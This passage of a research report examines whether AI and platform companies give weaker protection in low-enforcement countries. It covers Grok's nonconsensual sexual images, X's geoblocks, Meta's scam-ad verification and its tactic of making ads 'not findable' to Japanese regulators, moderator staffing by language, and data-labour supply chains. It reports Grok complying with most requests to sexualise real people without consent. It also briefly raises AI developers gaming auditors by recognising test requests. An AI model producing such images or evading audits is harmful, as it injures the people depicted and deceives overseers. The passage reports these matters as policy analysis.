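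OpenAI was testing a price in India, not a dangerous capability. ChatGPT Go cost 399 rupees a month, under $5, while the Plus plan cost about $20. Engadget's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Go plan arrives in India only for under $5* reports that Go lacked GPT-5's advanced reasoning and that India had more ChatGPT users than any country except the United States. The size of that user base is a good commercial reason to begin there, whatever the state of Indian AI law. In November 2025 OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of Go, according to ICAI's *OpenAI Launches One-Year Free Access to ChatGPT Go for Indian Users*. Cheap access does make it more important that safeguards work well in Indian languages, because more people depend on them.

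ChatGPT Health comes closer to fitting the charge. OpenAI opened early access to people in low-enforcement countries but not to Europeans, and said the purpose was "to learn and continue refining the experience". It then changed a privacy safeguard because of what it learned. During early access, ChatGPT kept health information in a separate space and never used it in other chats. But more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside that space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The July version can use connected health data in any chat, though by default it asks permission first. OpenAI also added checks before the chatbot passes such data to other apps.

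But Americans were also eligible for early access, and only they could connect medical records, so the testers who could share the most sensitive data lived in the United States. The full launch also began there, a day after a user sued OpenAI over dangerous health advice. A company trying to avoid being held responsible would have been unlikely to choose the US. OpenAI has not published how many early users lived in each country. The charge would look stronger if most were in India or Nigeria.

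No company in the ten launches tried a risky product in low-enforcement countries while keeping it from Americans. The table gives more support to the complaint that people in those countries can get a product, or a more intrusive version of it, before they get the protections that others have. Meta's ads and its limits for teens fit that complaint, but OpenAI's age prediction shows the opposite pattern. The companies' explanations (feedback, care, regional requirements and government requests) are consistent with the dates, but only internal records could confirm them. Launch notices would also miss any unannounced tests on a small share of users in one country.

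## When an AI product causes harm, does the response depend on the country?

The clearest case of a company openly varying its response by country is X's response to images made by Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network. In January 2026, after Grok had made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, X announced one restriction for all users and another only for places where the images were illegal.

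### How the Grok scandal unfolded

xAI launched Grok's image-editing feature on December 29, 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Users could ask Grok, in a public post on X, to alter a photo that somebody else had uploaded. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results where anyone could see them.

AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, analysed over 20,000 images that Grok made around the turn of the year. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, and 2% appeared to show minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

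The total is very uncertain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated it at about three million images, according to DutchNews' *Dutch ban Elon Musk’s Grok undressing app over abusive images* (2026). Copyleaks, a deepfake-detection company, estimated that at one point Grok was making about one nonconsensual sexual image a minute. At that rate, three million images would take almost six years, so the two estimates probably count different things.

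X first put the responsibility on users. Fortune (2026) reported that X said it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and that it repeated Elon Musk's warning that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On January 9, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that free users could still make a few images putting people in bikinis before Grok asked them to subscribe for $8 a month.

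Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. California's attorney general announced another on January 14, and X published its new restrictions later that day.

### What X restricted, and where

X said it had stopped the Grok account, which replies to public posts, from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including paying ones. X also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The geoblock would cover both the Grok account and "Grok in X", the version of the chatbot inside the social network.

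News reports sometimes merged the two restrictions. For example, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) began by describing the editing restriction as applying only where such editing is illegal. The table separates the restrictions by product.

| Where the user asks | Editing a real person's photo | Generating an image of a real person |
|---|---|---|
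| Grok account, in public posts on X | Restricted in all countries | Restricted where illegal |
| Grok inside X | Not mentioned | Restricted where illegal |
| Standalone Grok app and website | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Read literally, X's statement did not bar users in countries with no relevant law from using Grok to undress someone in an image, as long as they did it in a private chat inside X. It also did not restrict the standalone app for anyone. X may have intended more than it wrote, and "generating" could include editing.

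X didn't publish a list of the countries where it considered the images illegal, so a woman in Kenya could not tell whether the second restriction applied there. The list would have mattered mainly for images of adults, since sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. Most countries in Comparitech's survey had no deepfake laws, although older laws on obscenity or harassment could still make such images illegal.

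The geoblock also depends on the location of the person making the image, not the person in it. If a woman lives in a country that bans these images, people there can't make one of her with Grok on X, but users in countries without a ban still can. A restriction meant to follow national law therefore gives her only part of the protection she is supposed to have under that law.

This statement ties protection to local law more explicitly than any other company statement discussed so far, but it does not require a country to have an AI regulator. X could have listed a country with an enforceable obscenity law and no AI rules, and might have left out one with an AI agency but no law on such images.

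### Did the restrictions work?

The first restriction seems to have largely worked on the public account, which Reuters found was no longer producing sexualised images in the same numbers. But users could still make them in other ways. On January 15, the Associated Press found that free users could still open the editing tool on X and on the standalone app and website, and that a free account in California could generate images of people in bikinis, Kurtenbach reported. A day later the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, found in *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* that bikini edits still worked in the United States, both inside X and in the standalone app. LBC relayed a Guardian test in which the separate Grok Imagine tool made videos of real women undressing when reporters had asked only for bikinis.

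Reuters ran the most systematic test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Chance alone would produce a change of that size about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence that xAI had fixed anything in between. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every request when given the same or nearly identical prompts. All four companies faced the same law, so the law can't explain why only Grok complied.

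Reuters didn't report the American and British results separately. The UK would have been a good test of the geoblock, because people who create nonconsensual sexualised images there can face prosecution. Yet Grok altered a photo of a London reporter's colleague. X may not have included the UK in the geoblock, its filter may have failed, or the reporter may have used the standalone product, which X's statement did not cover.

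The fullest evidence from outside the US and Europe comes from Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, whose staff tested grok.com and grokimagine.ai between January 9 and 16 (ANPD, 2026). When staff asked grok.com for a nude image of a particular person without supplying a photo, it returned a blurred image and would not remove the blur. When they supplied a photo of a consenting colleague, one of the tools changed his clothes and put him in a sexualised setting.

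The ANPD doesn't specify which site altered the photo, who runs grokimagine.ai or whether the test took place before or after X's announcement. Its result is therefore weak evidence of whether the January 14 restrictions worked in Brazil. Later evidence is stronger. On February 11, the ANPD and two other Brazilian authorities found that preliminary tests indicated Grok was still generating sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026).

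None of these tests compared the same request from a country where the images were illegal and one where they were not. The documented failures occurred in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil, where authorities were pursuing X at the time. This suggests the safeguards were weak in general, but doesn't show they were weaker in low-enforcement countries. In June, WIRED found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), though users may have made some of them before January.

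### What the authorities obtained

The UK had a strict online safety law and an active regulator, but the law had a large gap. In February, Ofcom said it had limited powers over images created by standalone chatbots and was not investigating xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could investigate X for how the images spread, but not xAI for building the tool that made them.

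Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the investigation was still open in October. Ofcom had issued no provisional decision and had narrowed the case to focus on illegal content. During the investigation, its legal powers to demand information allowed it to discover that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this immediately, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

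The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and had not announced a decision by early December. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that the EU should enforce this duty vigorously before adding new ones, such as December's ban on nudification tools.

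A Dutch court moved much faster. Offlimits, a centre that fights online sexual abuse, sued in February. xAI's lawyers told the court that strict safeguards had been in place since January 20, Tech Policy Press reported, but the judge found that reasonable doubt remained. On March 26 the court banned the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents without their consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make illegal images, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

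The Dutch order could help people in countries that had no part in the case. Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok doesn't check where victims live, so xAI can obey only by removing the function worldwide. This is the winning side's interpretation, and xAI could try to block requests from Dutch users and hope that few people elsewhere upload photos of Dutch residents. Still, the order differs from X's geoblock because it protects victims by residence. Such a rule is hard to obey in one country alone, since a photo rarely shows where its subject lives. Ghana could therefore benefit from the Dutch rule without passing any law. But the penalty would stop growing after 100 days, so a company determined to keep the function could decide to pay it.

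Brazil had no comprehensive AI law, so its data protection authority, the ANPD, used the country's general data protection law. The ANPD reasoned that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data, so X needed a legal basis to make one. It also argued that X's own rules, which had banned nonconsensual sexual images since before Grok existed, gave people a legitimate expectation that X's own tool would not make such images. A voluntary promise can thus acquire legal force through an older law, even in a country with no statute on AI models.

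In January the Brazilian authorities asked X to stop the images. In February they found its answer insufficient because X had supplied no technical documentation or other evidence that its measures worked. Firstpost reported that X claimed to have deleted thousands of posts. The authorities gave X five working days to document its fixes and required monthly reports on removals and suspensions. In late November they were still checking AI platforms' safeguards, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

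India got a quicker result. Its technology ministry wrote to X on January 2 and gave it 72 hours to comply, according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*. The ministry judged X's first reply inadequate. Unnamed government sources told the Deccan Herald that X later blocked about 3,500 items, deleted more than 600 accounts and said it would comply with Indian law. Nobody has published how many images Indian users made or how many Indian women appeared in them, so these numbers don't show whether X dealt with most of the problem there.

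xAI has also challenged a law of the kind its geoblock depends on. In July it sued Minnesota over the state's nudification law, as Magalhães (2026), in *IA de Elon Musk processa estado dos EUA para continuar gerando nudes*, reports. If a court strikes down such a law, a policy of following local law may leave people there with less protection.

### What pushed X to act?

X announced its restrictions after criticism from several governments and the press within two weeks, so we can't tell which government's action mattered most. The announcement came four days after Indonesia blocked Grok and on the same day that California announced its investigation. By then X also faced investigations in Britain, a warning from France, a demand from India for stricter controls and unfavourable news coverage around the world.

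Existing laws did not stop Grok from generating nonconsensual intimate images. The United States had already made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and Britain and the EU required platforms to manage such risks. The laws may still have shaped the remedy, because X used them to decide where its second restriction would apply.

Blocking a service is one of the few quick options for a state without an AI regulator, because it requires neither engineers nor a local office of the developer. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that Malaysia and the Philippines later lifted their blocks, which suggests that officials there considered the changes good enough. But a block also cuts off everyone who uses the service lawfully. It doesn't show whether the company's fix works, and a company may ignore a block in a country where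 it earns little. A block also can't stop somebody abroad from making an image of a person inside the country.

The timing only weakly supports the idea that active regulators get better treatment. India, Indonesia and Malaysia saw changes within days of acting, while the British and European investigations were undecided for most of the year. Formal investigations could still produce more lasting results, such as fines and access to internal records. But X's remedy gave no country the kind of evidence Brazil asked for.

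### Who has to hear about an AI incident?

Most of these authorities learned about Grok from users, researchers and reporters. Incident-reporting rules are supposed to make the company notify them, but the main ones cover other kinds of events.

| Rule | Events covered | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for the most capable models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
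| California's SB 53 | Theft or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California's SB 53, where someone faces imminent death or serious injury | The same events | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The Grok images would probably not have triggered a report in California, because even millions of them don't meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The EU's fundamental rights category arguably covers them, but in January 2026 the European AI Office could not yet penalise a developer for failing to report, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

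Neither rule requires the company to tell the victim or guarantees a report to a government elsewhere. From 2027, California's emergency office is due to publish an anonymised annual summary that people in any country can read, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If a model's failure hurt people in Uganda, their government might learn about it months later from a summary that did not mention Uganda.

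Companies can volunteer more than is required, as OpenAI's governance framework allows. A country with little enforcement therefore depends on companies being willing to make contact and knowing whom to call.

### Police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

A shooting in Canada led OpenAI to change when it contacts the police. In February 2026 an attacker killed several people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the account did not show a credible and imminent threat. After this became public, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would use more flexible criteria for referrals and set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

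Canada had no comprehensive AI law at the time, so no AI regulator could have ordered these changes. But it had ministers who could demand a meeting, a national press that covered the case for weeks, and a market that OpenAI would not want to lose. The episode fits better with the theory that companies respond to rich countries and bad publicity than with the theory that they respond only to AI law.

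The more flexible criteria could help people outside Canada, because staff can apply them to an account in any country. The direct contact helps only Canada unless OpenAI sets up similar contacts elsewhere. Suppose a user in Lagos describes a plan to attack a school. The criteria would protect the pupils only if OpenAI's systems flagged the message, a reviewer understood it and the company knew which Nigerian police unit to alert.

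Equal treatment isn't obviously desirable. With more referrals, police will question more people who were only venting or writing fiction, and some governments might use the reports to pursue critics or minorities. A company could reasonably apply the same standard for recognising danger everywhere and still refuse to deal with some police forces. Publishing its criteria and the number of referrals by country would help outsiders see whether it was protecting users from abusive police or had never arranged police contacts in a given country.

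### Incidents that never enter the record

Companies sometimes respond in countries without comprehensive AI laws, as in India and Brazil. But both are very large markets whose authorities pursued X publicly, so they are weak evidence of what happens in smaller or poorer countries. None of the governments on Kurtenbach's list of those that had acted against Grok by mid-January was African, and there seems to be no documented response by X to a complaint from an African government about the images.

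Africans may still have been affected. An incident usually becomes public because a victim complains, a journalist investigates, a researcher collects data or an authority demands records. Each of these is less likely where victims fear being shamed, newsrooms are poor or the harmful material is in a language that few researchers read. Suppose Grok harmed 100 people in Ireland and 1,000 in Nigeria, and half of the Irish cases but only 2% of the Nigerian ones became public. There would be 50 public cases in Ireland and 20 in Nigeria.

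Under-reporting also distorts comparisons of how well companies respond. In countries with little enforcement, the cases that become public tend to involve celebrities, politicians or very large numbers of victims, and companies have the strongest reasons to respond to those. If X removes an image of a Kenyan minister within hours but ignores a Kenyan student's complaint, and newspapers report only the minister's case, X will appear to respond quickly in Kenya. Complaint numbers and response times for each country would correct this, but X did not publish them for the Grok images.

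## What do social media companies do where moderation rules are not enforced?

Complaint numbers and response times can show that a company protects some countries less than others, but not why. Internal documents from Meta, which builds frontier models and owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, provide better evidence about motive. Reuters reported on December 31, 2025 that Meta staff had worked out in these documents what it would cost to check who was buying the company's ads, and where Meta should do so. The Pulitzer Prizes has published the full article with Reuters' other prize-winning stories on Meta.

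### The cost of knowing who is advertising

A customer can buy most ads on Facebook with only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. If Meta doesn't check these details, a banned fraudster can sign up again under another name. Advertiser verification makes this harder, because the platform checks a customer's identity before accepting any ads. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and says it has now covered more than 90%.

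Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion. Blocking advertisers who remained unverified could also cost Meta up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Staff believed verification would reduce scams and that Meta could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks.

Meta instead adopted what staff called a "reactive only" stance. It would accept universal verification where lawmakers required it and resist such laws elsewhere. According to an earlier Reuters story in the same series, executives proposed a similar plan for scams in general to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in October 2024. Under that plan, the company would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would soon act.

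The fines Meta expected, up to $1 billion, were too small to outweigh the $3.5 billion it was earning every six months from just the scam ads that carried the most legal risk.

### How Taiwan's scam ads moved elsewhere

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time, got it, and still didn't satisfy the regulators. In 2024 the regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply.

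Meta's own tests found that verifying advertisers immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry reports falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation scams. Meta's figure is the better estimate of the effect of verification alone, because the ministry's figures cover only those two kinds of scam and Taiwan had also begun scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system and collecting reports from the public.

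Some of the improvement in Taiwan came from ads shifting to other countries. An advertiser can choose several countries for one campaign, and if Meta blocks the ads in Taiwan, its system shows them more often in the others. Meta staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would be too.

Suppose a fraudster's ad appears 100 times each in Taiwan, the Philippines and Kenya. Taiwan then requires verification, so Meta's system moves 80 of Taiwan's 100 showings to the other two countries, and the other 20 stop. Taiwan's count falls to zero, while the Philippines and Kenya get 140 each. Taiwan's regulator sees a complete success, but the total falls only from 300 to 280. Reuters doesn't report how much harm moved or which countries received it.

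The countries that received the ads weren't necessarily poor or weakly governed. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought ads that promised a 10% weekly return on investments. Meta's system blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, but the ads reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Americans had less protection from this kind of fraud than people in Taiwan. Taiwan is a market of only 23 million people, so its law is a more likely explanation for the difference than revenue.

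India and Thailand did not need an AI regulator to get Meta to check advertisers, but narrower rules have given users more limited protection. Under *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India* (2025), Meta asks advertisers of securities and investments for their registration with India's financial regulator. Meta began enforcing this as early as July 2025, yet Horwitz's ads still ran in India that November. They showed cryptocurrency, so Meta may not have classed them as securities ads. *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) announced checks for advertisers who met Meta's risk criteria, partly "to comply with local guidelines".

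### Making scam ads "not findable" in Japan

Meta feared that Japan would also require verification. Japanese officials were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams there. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

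The staff wrote that the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they found fewer than 100 scam ads a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" that it used in markets including the United States, India, Brazil and Thailand.

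Deleting the ads spared some people in Japan a fraud. But officials had been treating their searches as a sample of all the ads on the platform. Once Meta cleaned up those searches, officials could learn little from the results about the rest of the ads. AI developers could mislead auditors in a similar way if they recognised the auditors' test requests.

### Meta's reply

Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was misleading. He said that staff who delete a scam ad from the library also remove it from Meta's platforms, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. He disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. Verification, he said, is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools. He added that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from advertisers it considered verified, up from 55% in 2024, according to the documents.

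Stone also said that Meta's efforts were global, that it measured scams against one worldwide baseline, and that it had "aggressive targets" for the countries with the most scam activity. He said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. He had said earlier that the documents in the November story gave "a selective view", and that acting only when forced was not Meta's policy.

The 50% fall could mean that users are seeing fewer scams or that they have stopped reporting them. They had some reason to stop, since safety staff estimated in 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages. The global figure could also have fallen even if scams increased in the countries to which Taiwan's ads moved. Scam rates for each country before and after Taiwan's rule would largely resolve these questions, but Stone did not provide them.

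In March 2026, Meta went beyond the "reactive only" policy by announcing that it would expand verification so that verified advertisers bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year (Meta, 2026). If it succeeds, many people in countries without such a law will benefit. But the target is a share of worldwide revenue, so Meta could reach it while leaving more unverified ads in countries where ads are cheap. Meta also says that whether an advertiser must verify can still depend on where the ads appear. The announcement came three months after the Reuters story and after two US senators had called for investigations, so bad publicity may have prompted an expansion that most countries' laws had not.

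### Moderators by language

Platforms also decide how many people review posts in each language. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish these numbers for the EU's official languages. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for one April-to-September period lists 1,275 moderators for its worldwide service. English was the primary language of 1,117, German of 69, French of 67, Spanish of 15 and Portuguese of 5. Italian and Bulgarian had one each. X had reported 2,294 moderators in 2023, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023).

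A fairer comparison adjusts for how much people post in each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* does this by combining the EU reports with samples of tweets and YouTube videos. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 7.5% as many moderators as English on X, and 55% as many on YouTube. About 16 million X users in the EU had no moderator for their national language.

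Spanish and Portuguese are official EU languages, so the Act alone doesn't ensure that a language gets enough moderators. Most of their speakers live in Latin America, and the study suggests that platforms underinvest there. Part of the gap could come from how it is measured, if a platform counts only moderators who handle European posts while the content estimates cover the whole world. That shouldn't affect the figures for X, because its moderators handle reports from every country.

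Staffing matters only if it changes what users see. In the largest study of this, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets by how hateful and popular they were, and the reported number of moderators reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first. That number of moderators made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". Preventing 80% of the exposure to hate in German would have cost about $21 million a year. A comparable result in Arabic would have required at least ten times as many moderators as in German, partly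 because the software was worse at Arabic.

At the time, Germany had a law requiring platforms to remove illegal hate speech, with fines of up to €50 million. Yet only 16% of hateful German tweets had disappeared, compared with 20% across the eight languages studied. Tonneau and colleagues suggest the law failed because authorities fined platforms for poor reporting and procedures rather than for leaving posts up. Taiwan's threatened fine applied to each ad, which may be why it worked better.

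The study also sampled tweets from four countries where English is dominant. The table shows how many were gone after five months, including those that users themselves deleted.

| Country in the poster's profile | Hateful tweets removed | Scam tweets removed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 of 52 (15%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| India | 32 of 167 (19%) | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Kenya | 6 of 59 (10%) | 19 of 63 (30%) |
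| Nigeria | 4 of 51 (8%) | 12 of 33 (36%) |

The differences for hate speech are small enough to be chance. The gap for scams is too large to be chance if each tweet is independent, but one suspended network of accounts could have posted most of the 27 American tweets. The countries are also the ones the posters claimed, not the victims' countries. The scam gap is a good reason to study scams by country, but weak evidence that Twitter protected Americans better.

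Even in Europe, platforms have been cutting moderators. Meta's EU moderator count fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between two reports in 2026, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report these numbers but doesn't set a minimum.

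The published figures also have flaws. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found problems in the reports of all eight platforms they checked for the second half of 2025. X, for example, gave accuracy figures for its automated moderation in only 7 of the EU's 24 official languages, while Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. No comparable EU figures exist for Hausa, Amharic or Burmese, because the Act doesn't require them.

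### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The best-known moderation failures happened in two countries whose languages few moderators spoke. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, which for many people in Myanmar was effectively the internet. United Nations investigators called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese.

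Part of the difficulty was technical, because many phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese with a non-standard system called Zawgyi, which made posts harder for software to read. But Facebook could have hired more Burmese speakers at any time. In 2018, after the UN and the press had exposed the problem, it increased its Burmese-language reviewers to about 100, banned the head of the army from the platform and admitted that it had not done enough. Rohingya refugees later sued the company in California for $150 billion, and a federal court dismissed the case.

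War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. That year, Facebook had no automated system for finding hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the country's main languages, according to documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Facebook said it had since added such systems.

In November 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, after Facebook posts had named and accused him. His son, who says he had reported the posts, sued Meta in Kenya, where contractors moderated posts from the region. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction, but in April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case, without deciding whether Meta was liable.

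A local regulator might not have helped in either country. Myanmar's army was spreading the hatred, and Ethiopia's government was fighting in the war. A regulator that answered to either of them could have used its powers to silence critics. In Myanmar, the pressure that worked came from abroad, and it came only after the worst of the violence.

### How much of this applies to AI models?

Meta could decide on verification country by country because the costs and lost revenue arose separately in each country. Leaving Kenya without verification saves money on checks and keeps Kenyan ad sales. By contrast, a developer mostly trains a model's refusals once, so a laxer version for Kenya would cost more and probably earn little.

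In August 2025, another Reuters story in the series described Meta's internal rules for building and training its chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. Reuters mentions no separate rules for particular countries, so both the rule and its removal probably affected children in many countries at once.

Other AI safeguards cost extra in each country or language, and these are more like verification or moderation.

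| AI safeguard | Extra cost of covering another country | Comparison with social media |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Almost none for the same model | Weak |
| Training a model to refuse | Little, unless the country's languages need new examples | Weak |
| Automated filters | Mainly the cost of adding languages | Partial |
| Identity checks for access to powerful models | A check for each customer, knowledge of local documents, lost sales | Close to advertiser verification |
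| Age checks | Much the same, plus local privacy rules | Close to advertiser verification |
| Human review of suspicious accounts | Reviewers who know the language and local context | Close to moderation |
| User support and contacts with police | Local staff or partners | Close to moderation |

Identity checks for AI users are the closest match to Meta's case. A developer that required them only where the law does would save money and keep customers elsewhere, as Meta did. Harm could also move, but not automatically. Meta's system itself showed the blocked ads to people in other countries, whereas someone who failed an AI company's identity check would have to find another way in, perhaps by using a VPN to appear to be in a country without checks.

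As with cyber safeguards, the risk of cross-border attacks gives a developer a reason to check customers' identities everywhere. This reason is weaker for age checks and user support, which mostly protect local users.

The comparison with social media companies is also closer when a harmful feature makes money. In January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers before it restricted what they could make. A developer that sells ads in its chatbot would face the same choice as Meta did about verifying advertisers. But in countries without a regulator, neither case gives a developer much reason to weaken a model's refusal to help build a bomb.

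## Do labour standards hold for the workers who train and moderate AI?

Companies need people who know the language to review suspicious accounts and moderate posts, and they often hire them through contractors in countries with little enforcement. They hire many of their data workers, who label text and images or rate a model's replies, the same way. Several large companies have promised decent conditions for this work, but in Kenya, where the evidence is fullest, conditions have often fallen short. Workers in the United States and Spain have had some of the same problems, so a missing regulator can't be the whole explanation.

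### What did companies promise data workers?

The joint safety commitments set no standards for data workers. The White House commitments mention workers only in a promise to support education and training so that people can benefit from AI. The Seoul commitments concern the risks of the models. The usage data that companies promised in New Delhi won't show how contractors treat the people who train AI.

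A developer could keep all its safety commitments while its contractors underpaid all their labelers. Labelers' conditions in Nairobi are therefore evidence about how companies keep promises in general, but little evidence about whether they keep their safety commitments.

The promises about these workers are in documents other than the frontier safety commitments. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, published guidance in 2021 on how AI companies should buy data work. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, then drew up guidelines with the nonprofit's help. The guidelines include pay above the local living wage, a small trial before each project and clear instructions.

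SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) that Google has adopted guidelines on ethical sourcing and that Microsoft identified human rights risks in its AI supply chain, including low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions. But SOMO argues that companies disclose too little about their vendors for outsiders to judge whether these measures work.

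Large companies also have codes of conduct for suppliers, which typically require contractors to obey local labour law. That can give workers little protection. No Kenyan minimum wage covers data labelling, according to *Life After Meta* (2026) by WageIndicator, a foundation that compares wages across countries. A promise of a living wage goes further than the law, but only if the company checks what its contractors pay.

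### How responsibility moves down the chain

A developer decides what it needs labelled and contracts an outsourcing firm, which hires the workers, sets their wages and targets, and arranges any counselling. The firm may pass some of the work to another firm or to an online platform where self-employed people do small tasks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* describes how the African Content Moderators Union and a Swiss nonprofit traced such chains from 39 African countries. Most of the subcontractors they found were in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and the clients included Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

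SOMO used public sources to link at least 30 suppliers to five large technology companies. It can show which suppliers work for which companies and what happened when a client left. It did not review the contracts, so it cannot show the agreed prices or labour terms.

Each link in the supply chain gives a company a reason to say that another company is responsible for the workers. SOMO notes that Google and Meta have denied in court that they employ their vendors' workers. The vendors do employ them, but a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, so asking that client for more money is risky. Appen, a large data-work company, has said that its customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities". At the bottom of the chain, many workers have short contracts or no written terms, and some are not covered by national labour law at all, according to *Invisible Workers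 Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ.

A company with dozens of suppliers can't supervise every payslip, and a local employer should know local law better, so there is a reasonable defence of this arrangement. But the client controls several things that matter a great deal to workers, including the material they see, how much money is available to pay them and when the project ends. Some clients are also part-owners. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and SOMO counts at least nine other data-work companies with investment from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Scale AI told SOMO that it remained independent and that nothing linked Meta's investment to workers' earnings or opportunities.

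Cloud services lengthen the chain further. Amazon recommends labelling vendors to its cloud customers and checks the vendors' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. SOMO found no indication that it also checks their labour conditions. A hospital that buys labelling this way could easily not know who does the work or what they earn.

### OpenAI's contractor in Kenya

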